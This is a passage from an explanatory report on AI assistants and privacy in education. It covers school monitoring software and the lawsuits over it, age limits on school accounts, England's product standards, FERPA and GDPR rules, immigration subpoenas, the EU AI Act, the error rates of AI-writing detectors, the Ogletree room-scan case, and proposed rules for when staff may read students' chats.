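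Vendors and school staff also make a serious case for monitoring. Patterson compares unmonitored children to children on a playground "without fences or recess monitors", and points out that schools could be liable if they miss a threat. Amy Bennett of Lightspeed Systems, a competitor, says the software helps understaffed schools act early instead of punishing pupils later. Chele Pierce, a school counsellor in Vancouver, finds even false alarms useful because they let her meet students she doesn't know, though some of those students may not welcome meeting her that way.

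The alerts can also put students' privacy at risk. When the reporters asked Vancouver's schools for records about the kinds of content Gaggle had flagged, staff sent links to screenshots without realising that the screenshots weren't password-protected. The reporters received almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. In them, at least six students had written about being gay or transgender, or about gender dysphoria. Monitoring software collects a district's most sensitive student writing in one place, which makes it easier for an intruder to find.

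The district apologised, and Gaggle now requires a login to view screenshots after 72 hours. It says the links must work without a login until then because emergency contacts often read alerts on their phones late at night. Quick access matters in an emergency, but a phone can stay logged in, so three days of open access seems hard to justify.

### Lawsuits over monitoring

Courts have so far said little about whether this monitoring is legal. In August 2025, nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district, arguing that its searches of their files violated their rights to free speech and freedom from unreasonable searches. Several were student journalists. They say the district broke a promise to exempt their work from monitoring (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*).

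During the case, the district replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without a board vote. Students who asked for the records waited months. In April 2026, Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled that the district had violated the state's open records law. She also dismissed the graduates' requests for an order against the monitoring, because they were no longer subject to it (Lawrence Journal-World, *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*, 2026). In July she ordered the district to pay about $113,000 in legal fees and costs. A jury trial on the remaining claims is due in January 2027.

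The district says it uses such software to comply with laws such as the Children's Internet Protection Act. That law requires schools to filter the web and to have a policy of monitoring pupils online, but not to track identifiable pupils. The new software is narrower in one respect, because it monitors only Google's office tools, for signs of self-harm, violence and inappropriate images, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote*.

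*Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) describes a second case, *Merrill v. Marana Unified School District*, in which a school suspended an Arizona student over an unsent email despite his clean record. He was at home, using a school laptop to draft a message to his English teacher about a bad grade. He typed a joke about shooting up the school, read it aloud to his mother and deleted it. The principal phoned her within an hour.

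In 2021, the Supreme Court held in *Mahanoy v. B. L.* that schools have much less power over what students say off campus. EFF, a digital rights group, argues in a brief that using a school laptop does not automatically put a student "on campus". The Court left schools some power over threats against teachers and pupils, so the student's pending case may depend largely on whether a deleted joke counts as a threat. Dunn thinks the student has a strong case.

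A parent also filed a proposed class action against another monitoring company. In *Hunter v. Securly, Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed the case because she lacked standing, meaning the right to bring it in federal court. The ruling therefore does not establish that the company's monitoring was lawful.

### Companion features and age limits

Companion-style features, such as a name and personality, affectionate language or memory of what a child confided last week, make an assistant seem like a friend. They could harm privacy as well as wellbeing, because a child who thinks a friend is listening will probably say more, and the company may keep what the child says.

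OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), this version should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It also reminds teenagers to take breaks and warns them about sharing private images. OpenAI has begun to publish tests of how its models handle subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders with under-18s, but it does not list emotional dependence among those subjects.

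OpenAI designed that version for use outside the classroom. School accounts have their own age rules:

| Product | Which pupils may use it on a school account | How the age is set |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini app and Gemini Notebook | All ages, with some Gemini features restricted under 18 | The school marks accounts as under 18 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | 13 and over | The school gives each account an age group |
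| ChatGPT for Teachers | None; it is for staff | No pupil accounts |
| Claude for Teachers | None; it is for staff | No pupil accounts |

A minimum age of 13 partly spares a company from obtaining parental consent under COPPA. Google (2026) does not set one for Gemini on school accounts, so each school has to decide whether a seven-year-old should have a chatbot. Microsoft tells administrators to label pupils aged 13 and over "NotAdult" and younger ones "Minor", so a mistake in one field could give a 12-year-old access.

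Schools already know their pupils' birth dates, so they can set these ages without collecting anything new. With a personal account, the company has to estimate the user's age or ask for proof. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system predicts whether a user is under 18 and may change its prediction over time. Some users can correct a mistake by verifying their age through another company, Persona.

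Age prediction and age verification both intrude on privacy. A company that predicts ages from behaviour has to analyse adults' use as well as children's. Verification usually involves a photograph of the user's face or an identity document, which a thief could misuse and the user could not easily replace. Prediction seems the better starting point because most people never have to hand over a document. But an 18-year-old student who mostly asks for help with coursework may be mistaken for a 16-year-old, and would then have to choose between a restricted assistant and an identity check.

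Parents can link their ChatGPT accounts to a teenager's, but they cannot read the conversations. OpenAI may notify them in a few high-risk situations, and *ChatGPT for Teens* says the company shares only what is needed to support the teenager's safety. An American 15-year-old may have more privacy from her parents on her own account than on her school's, since FERPA could let them read the school's logs.

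### England's product safety standards

The UK Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) sets out standards for AI products in English schools and colleges. It is the most detailed official attempt to combine filtering, monitoring, privacy and emotional safeguards. The standards are guidance for suppliers, not law, and the department last updated them in January 2026.

Filters must block harmful material throughout a conversation, including in other languages and when pupils misspell words. They should also work when a pupil uses a school account on her own phone, and adjust to her age and any special educational needs.

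The department expects products to record prompts and responses and to alert staff to harmful searches or signs that a child is at risk. Before a school can activate a product, the supplier should confirm the contact details of the designated safeguarding lead, the staff member in charge of child protection. Otherwise, a suicide warning could go to someone who has left the school.

Products should also look for signs of distress in how pupils use them, such as a sudden increase in late-night use or repeated refusals to end a session. Depending on the risk, they should suggest sources of support or alert the safeguarding lead. They should always direct the pupil to a person who can help, and never suggest keeping a secret.

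The emotional standards go further than OpenAI's rules for teenagers. Products should avoid human-like names, characters and phrases such as "I think", except in short, clearly marked role-play for learning. They should not invite pupils to talk about their feelings, and they should have time limits that pupils cannot bypass. Alongside's chatbot, which told lonely pupils "I understand it must be hard to feel so alone", would apparently not have met these standards. There is a reasonable case for such warmth, because a distressed child may ignore a cold list of phone numbers, but a chatbot can kindly direct her to a counsellor without claiming to understand her.

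The department wants suppliers to store only the minimum data needed for monitoring and safeguarding, limit who can see it and use it for nothing else. A product may keep what a pupil says only if this directly supports her learning or is required for monitoring. The monitoring exception is wide, because a product needs a history of a pupil's conversations to find patterns of distress.

The department tries to limit the intrusion by having products report how much each pupil shares about her feelings without directly revealing what she wrote. Her teacher might still learn that she confides in the software every night. A school could reduce this risk by showing teachers only how much time each pupil spends on schoolwork and reporting signs of distress only to the safeguarding lead.

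The standards set no maximum rate of false alarms and no fixed period for deleting logs. A supplier could apparently meet them with a tool as inaccurate as the one in Lawrence, so schools should ask for test results and a deletion date. The standards also let the supplier and the school agree how quickly a high-risk alert must arrive. If nobody at the school will read a message sent at 11 p.m. until morning, the assistant should tell the pupil that and give her the number of someone who will answer.

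## How do AI assistants affect the balance of power between students and staff?

AI assistants mostly strengthen the institution's position. A student often cannot refuse a tool that her course requires, and the people who mark her work, or their colleagues, may be able to read what she typed into it. Staff have a similar problem with their employer. The law limits some uses of this power, especially in Europe, but a lot depends on each school or university's own rules.

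### Can a student refuse?

Suppose a lecturer asks her class to agree to use an AI tutor that stores their questions. A student who dislikes the idea has to consider that refusing might annoy the person who will mark her exam. The lecturer might not mind, but the student can't be sure.

Consent is valid under the GDPR only if people give it freely. Under recital 43, an explanatory note that precedes its articles, consent should not count where there is a clear imbalance between the two sides, particularly if one is a public authority.

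Sweden's data protection authority applied this reasoning to a school in the municipality of Skellefteå that had tried using facial recognition to record attendance. According to Computer Weekly, the trial tracked 22 students for a few weeks with their parents' consent. The authority fined the municipality 200,000 kronor (about €20,000). The authority's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019) explains that consent was invalid because of the "clear imbalance" between the students and the school. The school had also used sensitive biometric data unlawfully and had not assessed the risks properly. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, the authority considered facial recognition disproportionate for taking attendance.

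The school board appealed. The Swedish association of local authorities supported the appeal, arguing that people need to test new technologies to learn about them. That is true, but a school could test a camera on adult volunteers first.

The decision does not stop schools from requiring software as part of their public task, but they must still argue that the tool is necessary, even if they have signed forms. American schools usually do not need students' consent because of FERPA's school official exception.

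An institution can still offer an alternative, but it has to be one that students can realistically choose. If the AI tutor comments on a draft within a minute and the human alternative takes three weeks, most students will choose the tutor whatever they think of its privacy policy. The alternative should teach the same material, earn the same credit and arrive in time to be useful. Students should also be able to choose it without giving a reason, preferably through an administrator who does not mark their work. This takes staff time, so a department should plan for the possibility that a third of the class could opt out.

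### Who can read the conversations?

Instructors can routinely read students' chats in some tools built for teaching. General chatbots under an education licence usually hide chats from lecturers, but the institution can often still get them. Microsoft's Purview tools let authorised administrators search and export Copilot prompts and answers. Google Vault offers a similar function for Gemini, and OpenAI has a compliance interface for ChatGPT Edu. Somantix Ledger, a technology blog, reports that OpenAI's new terms for company workspaces let administrators open, export or delete conversations and decide how long to keep them.

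Universities describe staff access to students' chats very differently. Sonoma State's *Will faculty be able to see or request to see any conversations* tells students that nobody on campus or in the California State University system can view their ChatGPT conversations, which are "all private to you". That may be true in daily practice, but no university can promise it without exceptions, because a court could order the university to produce the chats.

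Staff at CU Boulder, a public university in Colorado, cannot view ChatGPT chats except when necessary for legal or compliance purposes, in which case IT security staff may request specific data from OpenAI. However, the university's *ChatGPT Edu and Public ChatGPT Feature Comparison* describes a narrower rule, under which only security staff and lawyers can view conversations, "as legally required". The difference matters when a lecturer suspects a student of cheating. A misconduct inquiry could count as a compliance purpose, but the law would rarely require the university to read the student's chats for one.

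Administrators can also learn about users without opening their chats. According to CU Boulder's *ChatGPT Edu*, the university collects details about each user, including name, email address, role and department, to measure how much people use the service. A university could get most of what it needs from totals for each department.

### Police and immigration authorities

Government agencies may want student records too. FERPA has 16 exceptions to its consent rule, and none covers an informal request from an agency, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's guidance *Reaffirming Privacy Obligations While Facing New Challenges*. If chat logs are education records, a registrar therefore needs consent before sharing one with an officer who makes an informal request by phone.

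FERPA lets an institution comply with a lawful subpoena, which is a formal demand for evidence, but the institution must first make a reasonable effort to tell the student so that she can object. It can skip this step only in certain cases, such as when a court has ordered secrecy. An institution must obey a valid subpoena from a court unless it persuades the court to cancel or narrow it.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) often uses administrative subpoenas, which its own officers sign. ICE has to ask a federal court to enforce them, so a university can refuse to comply until a court orders it to. Legal advisers disagree about whether it may comply sooner. *Guidance for Higher Education on Immigrant Student Privacy and FERPA* (2025), from the Presidents' Alliance, a group of college leaders, warns that disclosure without a court order may violate FERPA. The ACLU thinks these subpoenas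 probably fit FERPA's exception, because the Education Department has accepted similar demands from the tax authorities. The ACLU's reading seems stronger, but waiting for a court order is safe under either reading.

ICE typically instructs recipients of its subpoenas to keep them secret. The ACLU's *Open Letter to College and University General Counsels* (2025) argues that ICE cannot impose secrecy on its own and advises universities to adopt a policy of telling the people concerned about subpoenas. In 2010, a federal judge temporarily stopped New York City's schools from answering an ICE subpoena because they had not given the required notice.

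Such demands are no longer unusual. The open letter discusses a subpoena that ICE issued in March 2025 in a case involving Columbia University. The Washington Examiner's *DHS subpoenas Harvard for foreign student records amid student visa battle* reports that in July 2025 the Department of Homeland Security announced administrative subpoenas for Harvard's records on international students going back to 2020, after Harvard refused earlier requests. A demand for "any and all records" about a student could include her conversations with an AI assistant, though a university could challenge wording that broad.

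Students on F-1 and J-1 visas have less protection, because their institutions must keep certain information about them and show it to immigration officers on request. This exception covers only the details the law specifies, such as enrolment and address, and does not include chatbot conversations.

These students may worry most about political speech. The Student Press Law Center's *Stanford Daily wins suit against targeting of international student speech* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in August against the government's use of immigration law to punish speech. The lawsuit followed the detention of several noncitizen students, including Rümeysa Öztürk of Tufts University, who had co-written an opinion article. A student who asks an assistant to edit such an article leaves her drafts in its logs, including sentences she decided not to publish. The ruling may make it harder to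 punish her for those drafts, but it does not stop an agency from seeking the logs.

FERPA also has an exception for emergencies. If an institution finds an "articulable and significant threat" to someone's health or safety, it may share student information with anyone who needs it to protect people. The Education Department will not second-guess that decision if it had a rational basis, according to the regulation on CustomsMobile. A university could therefore give the police a chat in which a student plans an attack. A student's immigration status alone is not such a threat.

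Some campus police forces have agreements to help ICE. FERPA does not protect records that a campus police unit creates for law enforcement, but it still protects education records that another office sends to the unit. A chat log should therefore not lose its protection when a dean forwards it to campus police.

### Do students ask less when staff can read their chats?

Students probably use an assistant less when they know staff can read their conversations. The most direct evidence comes from six experiments with 2,012 participants in total, conducted in laboratories, in real courses and online. Students used a robot teacher, whether physical or on a screen, more when it was confidential. The researchers measured how much students used the teacher, not which questions they stopped asking.

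One of the 17 students interviewed for *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025) said that people were scared to use AI in class because others might look down on them or think they were cheating. At home, the student said, "no one's watching them". The student was mainly describing embarrassment in front of classmates, but a lecturer who also gives marks could have a stronger effect.

Two studies suggest that a lecturer who monitors AI use to encourage honesty could make students less honest about it. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use* (2026) found that students with greater privacy concerns tended to be more anxious about how staff would judge them, and that some students feared disclosure would lead to closer scrutiny of their work. *Examining EAP Students' AI Disclosure Intention* (2026) found that students of academic English who expected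 staff to detect or question their AI use were more afraid of being judged negatively. Both studies rely largely on students' self-reports.

Teachers have good reasons to want some information about students' chats. If half a class asks the assistant the same question about photosynthesis, the lesson probably needs work. In *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), teachers who set up classroom chatbots mostly preferred alerts and summaries to reading every chat. One warned that parents might not want teachers "watching what my kid's doing at all times".

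*Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes showing instructors a short summary of each session instead of the transcript. This is a good compromise, but even a short summary can embarrass a student. She may not want her teacher to know, for example, that she asked for help with fractions eleven times. For lesson planning, a summary of the whole class could be enough.

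### Marks, placement and automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Failing a degree or losing a university place would clearly count as such an effect, but a score on a practice quiz would not. Placement in a lower maths set is harder to classify. The case for counting it is strongest if pupils in that set cannot take the exam that leads to the highest grades.

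Exceptions apply if a law authorises the decision, a contract makes it necessary or the person explicitly consents. Consent has the same weakness here as elsewhere in education. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the student can give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

A university cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a lecturer approve 200 AI marks in ten minutes. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a cheating score that a misconduct panel nearly always follows might also be an automated decision.

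The UK now allows more automated decisions, but people still have the right to challenge significant ones and to have a human intervene. The United States has no general federal equivalent, so students there mostly rely on their institution's appeal process. Public universities must also follow a fair procedure before suspending or expelling students.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. It also classifies several educational uses as high-risk. For these uses, institutions will have to assign trained people to oversee the system, tell students about it and keep its logs for at least six months. Keeping logs that long could conflict with a promise to delete data after 30 days.

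The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law delayed them until December 2, 2027 for these uses, according to Data Protection Report (2026). The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendment did not roll back anything already in force, so the emotion ban still applies.

| Use in education | Position under the EU AI Act |
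|---|---|
| Camera software that infers whether pupils are bored or anxious | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Software that decides on admissions, marks work or assesses what level a pupil should study at | Generally high-risk, with duties from December 2, 2027 |
| Software that looks for cheating during an exam | Generally high-risk, with duties from the same date |
| A chatbot that guesses a pupil's mood from her words | Not covered by the emotion ban, according to the European Commission's guidelines |
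| An AI detector that checks coursework | Unclear, because the entry on cheating refers to tests |

The ban does not cover the chatbot because the Commission applies it only to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a typing rhythm. This is a large gap in classrooms, since pupils may reveal more about their mood in a few typed sentences than on their faces. However, the gap also leaves room for software that checks pupils' writing for signs of self-harm.

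### AI detectors

An AI detector estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Early detectors made serious mistakes. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University ran 91 essays by non-native English speakers through seven detectors, which wrongly labelled an average of 61% of them as AI-written. The same detectors made almost no such mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. OpenAI withdrew its own detector that year because of its low accuracy.

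The best AI-writing detectors have improved a lot. Economists at the University of Chicago found in 2025 that the strongest commercial product they tested made almost no errors on medium-length and long passages. But an accused student may not know which product her lecturer used, and weaker or free ones are still available.

Even a low error rate produces false accusations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written and a detector catches 90 of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of the 900 honest essays, nine of the 99 flagged students are innocent, or one in 11. If it wrongly flags 5%, 45 of 135 are innocent, or one in three. A detector score can justify a closer look at an essay, but it should not be enough for a finding of misconduct.

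*Mapping Instructors' Attitudes Towards Cheating with AI* (2026), an analysis of online forum posts, found that some instructors already use detectors only to decide which essays to examine. One instructor justified a suspicion by saying that two detectors agreed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both detectors may mistake the same plain style for AI writing. An instructor who pastes an essay into a detector that the university has no contract with also gives the student's work to another company, just as pasting it into a personal ChatGPT account would.

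The same analysis describes a professor who told students that AI tools can leave traces in a file, then opened a Word document that "showed absolutely nothing". The bluff could work because students do not know what staff can see. It may frighten a few into confessing, but honest students will also conclude that the university is inspecting their files.

Punishments also vary. UChicago Computer Science describes a study in which some pupils reported punishments ranging from detention to a zero, while others said nobody at their school checked. Chanenson, one of the researchers, said that enforcement is left to chance without written rules.

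A student accused of using AI may have to give up privacy to clear her name. In October 2025, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that Australian Catholic University had asked accused students to hand over their notes and internet search histories. A search history could reveal things unrelated to the essay, such as a pregnancy or a job application. A lecturer can learn more by asking the student to explain her argument for ten minutes, although this is harder for an anxious student and takes a long time in a large class.

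### Remote exams and *Ogletree*

Exam software can lock a student's browser, record her through her webcam and use AI to flag suspicious movements. *Evaluation in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that lockdown browsers and eye-tracking webcams infringe students' rights and make them more anxious. In 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 over exam software from Respondus, partly because the software used biometric data.

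The best-known case in the United States concerns a much simpler practice, the room scan. In February 2021, Aaron Ogletree, a chemistry student at Cleveland State University in Ohio, was due to take a test in his bedroom. Two hours beforehand, the university told him that someone would check his surroundings. He replied that he had confidential tax documents lying around and no time to put them away. When the test began, a proctor asked him to show the room with his camera, and he did. The scan lasted less than a minute, other students could see it, and an outside vendor kept the recording.

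In *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), a federal district court held that a webcam scan of a student's room before an online exam was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the government. The judge weighed the student's privacy interest, how intrusive the scan was, the university's reason for it and how well it worked. He accepted that the scan was brief and that preventing cheating was a legitimate aim. But the scan showed the inside of a home, the university applied its policy inconsistently, and there was little evidence that scans stop cheating, and a student could get around one by leaving notes in another room.

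*Ogletree v. Cleveland State Univ* (Cassulo, 2023) explains that the court ordered the university not to scan Ogletree's room again unless he expressly consented or had a reasonable alternative. The court refused to extend the order to other students, partly because nobody else had objected. The lack of objections seems a poor measure of what those students wanted, since the proctor knew of no policy on refusals and would have reported any refusal to the professor.

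The ruling no longer stands. The university appealed, and the appeal court closed the case on December 4, 2023, according to the docket on PacerMonitor. Benne, in *The Constitution and Online Exams*, writes that the decision was "vacated for procedural reasons", so other courts can borrow its reasoning but not treat it as precedent. He also notes that the district court never considered whether Ogletree had consented by complying with the scan. Benne thinks future courts should consider the unequal power between teachers and students, and require that a student knew she could refuse.

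Even at its strongest, the ruling would not have protected most students. The Fourth Amendment does not normally bind private universities. The judge also distinguished Ogletree, an adult who had chosen to enrol, from schoolchildren, who have weaker privacy rights while in a school's care.

Respondus' *Our Take on the Ogletree Ruling* plays down the case as unusual, partly because university staff ran the exam over a video call. But the court found that the company's own software also asked Cleveland State students for a room scan. After the ruling, Respondus added a term under which students who take an exam at home agree to have themselves and their workspace recorded and analysed. Students see this term each time they start an exam, when refusing could mean missing the exam, which is hard to reconcile with free consent. A university could instead offer a supervised room on campus or set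 a project that needs no monitoring.

### Staff and teaching assistants

Staff have less power over their own data than over their students'. A teacher might ask an assistant how to handle a dispute with her head of department, who may be able to ask an administrator for the chat. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition protects her too, and its high-risk list includes software that monitors and evaluates workers. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that courts must consider whether an employer clearly warned an employee before monitoring their messages, and whether it had a good reason to read them.

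American public employees have weaker protection. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a city's search of messages a police officer had sent on a city-owned pager. State open records laws may also let a journalist or parent request a lecturer's prompts. Colorado's law covers CU Boulder employees, with exceptions for personal privacy.

Students can sometimes use the law to read what staff wrote about them. If a lecturer in Leeds types "Is this student lying about being ill?" into an AI assistant, the student can ask the university for a copy of the prompt, though the university may have to remove details about other people first. Staff should probably treat a prompt about a student like an email about her, and write only what they could defend if she read it.

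Graduate teaching assistants are both students and staff. FERPA generally excludes employee records, but the regulation on eCFR treats employment records as education records when the university employs someone because she is a student. A teaching assistant can therefore ask to see records about her work as well as her studies. A university secretary who takes an evening class has FERPA rights only over the records of her studies.

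A teaching assistant may use one AI account for both teaching and her own study. She might ask it about her students' essays and about a weak chapter of her thesis. If someone complains about her marking, an investigator who exports the whole account will also read about the thesis. This matters because her supervisor may be both her boss and her examiner. Separate workspaces for teaching and study would prevent most of this exposure. If the university can't provide them, it should limit any search to the course and dates in the complaint.

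### When should staff read a chat?

An institution that could never open a chat would fail some students. A pupil may be in danger, or a student may say that the assistant gave her racist feedback, a claim nobody can check without reading the conversation. A student appealing against a mark may want staff to see exactly what the assistant wrote. Courts and access requests can also require an institution to retrieve chats.

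These reasons justify reading particular conversations, but not browsing through everyone's. If a lecturer suspects that an assistant wrote a student's essay, she should not be able to open the chats herself, but she could take her evidence to the misconduct office. If the office thinks it needs the chats, any search should need a second person's approval and be limited to that assignment. The student should then get a copy of the results and a chance to respond before anyone decides the case.

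In an emergency, the staff member on duty can open the conversation immediately and record the reason, and someone else can review the decision the next day. In a small school, the reviewer may have to be the head teacher or someone from the district.

The software should log every time someone opens or exports a chat, and that person should not be able to edit the log. Normally the institution should also tell the student, unless this would endanger someone or a court forbids it. It could publish how many conversations staff opened each year and why. If a university says that it reads chats only in emergencies but then reports 400 searches for cheating, students will be able to see that it broke its promise.
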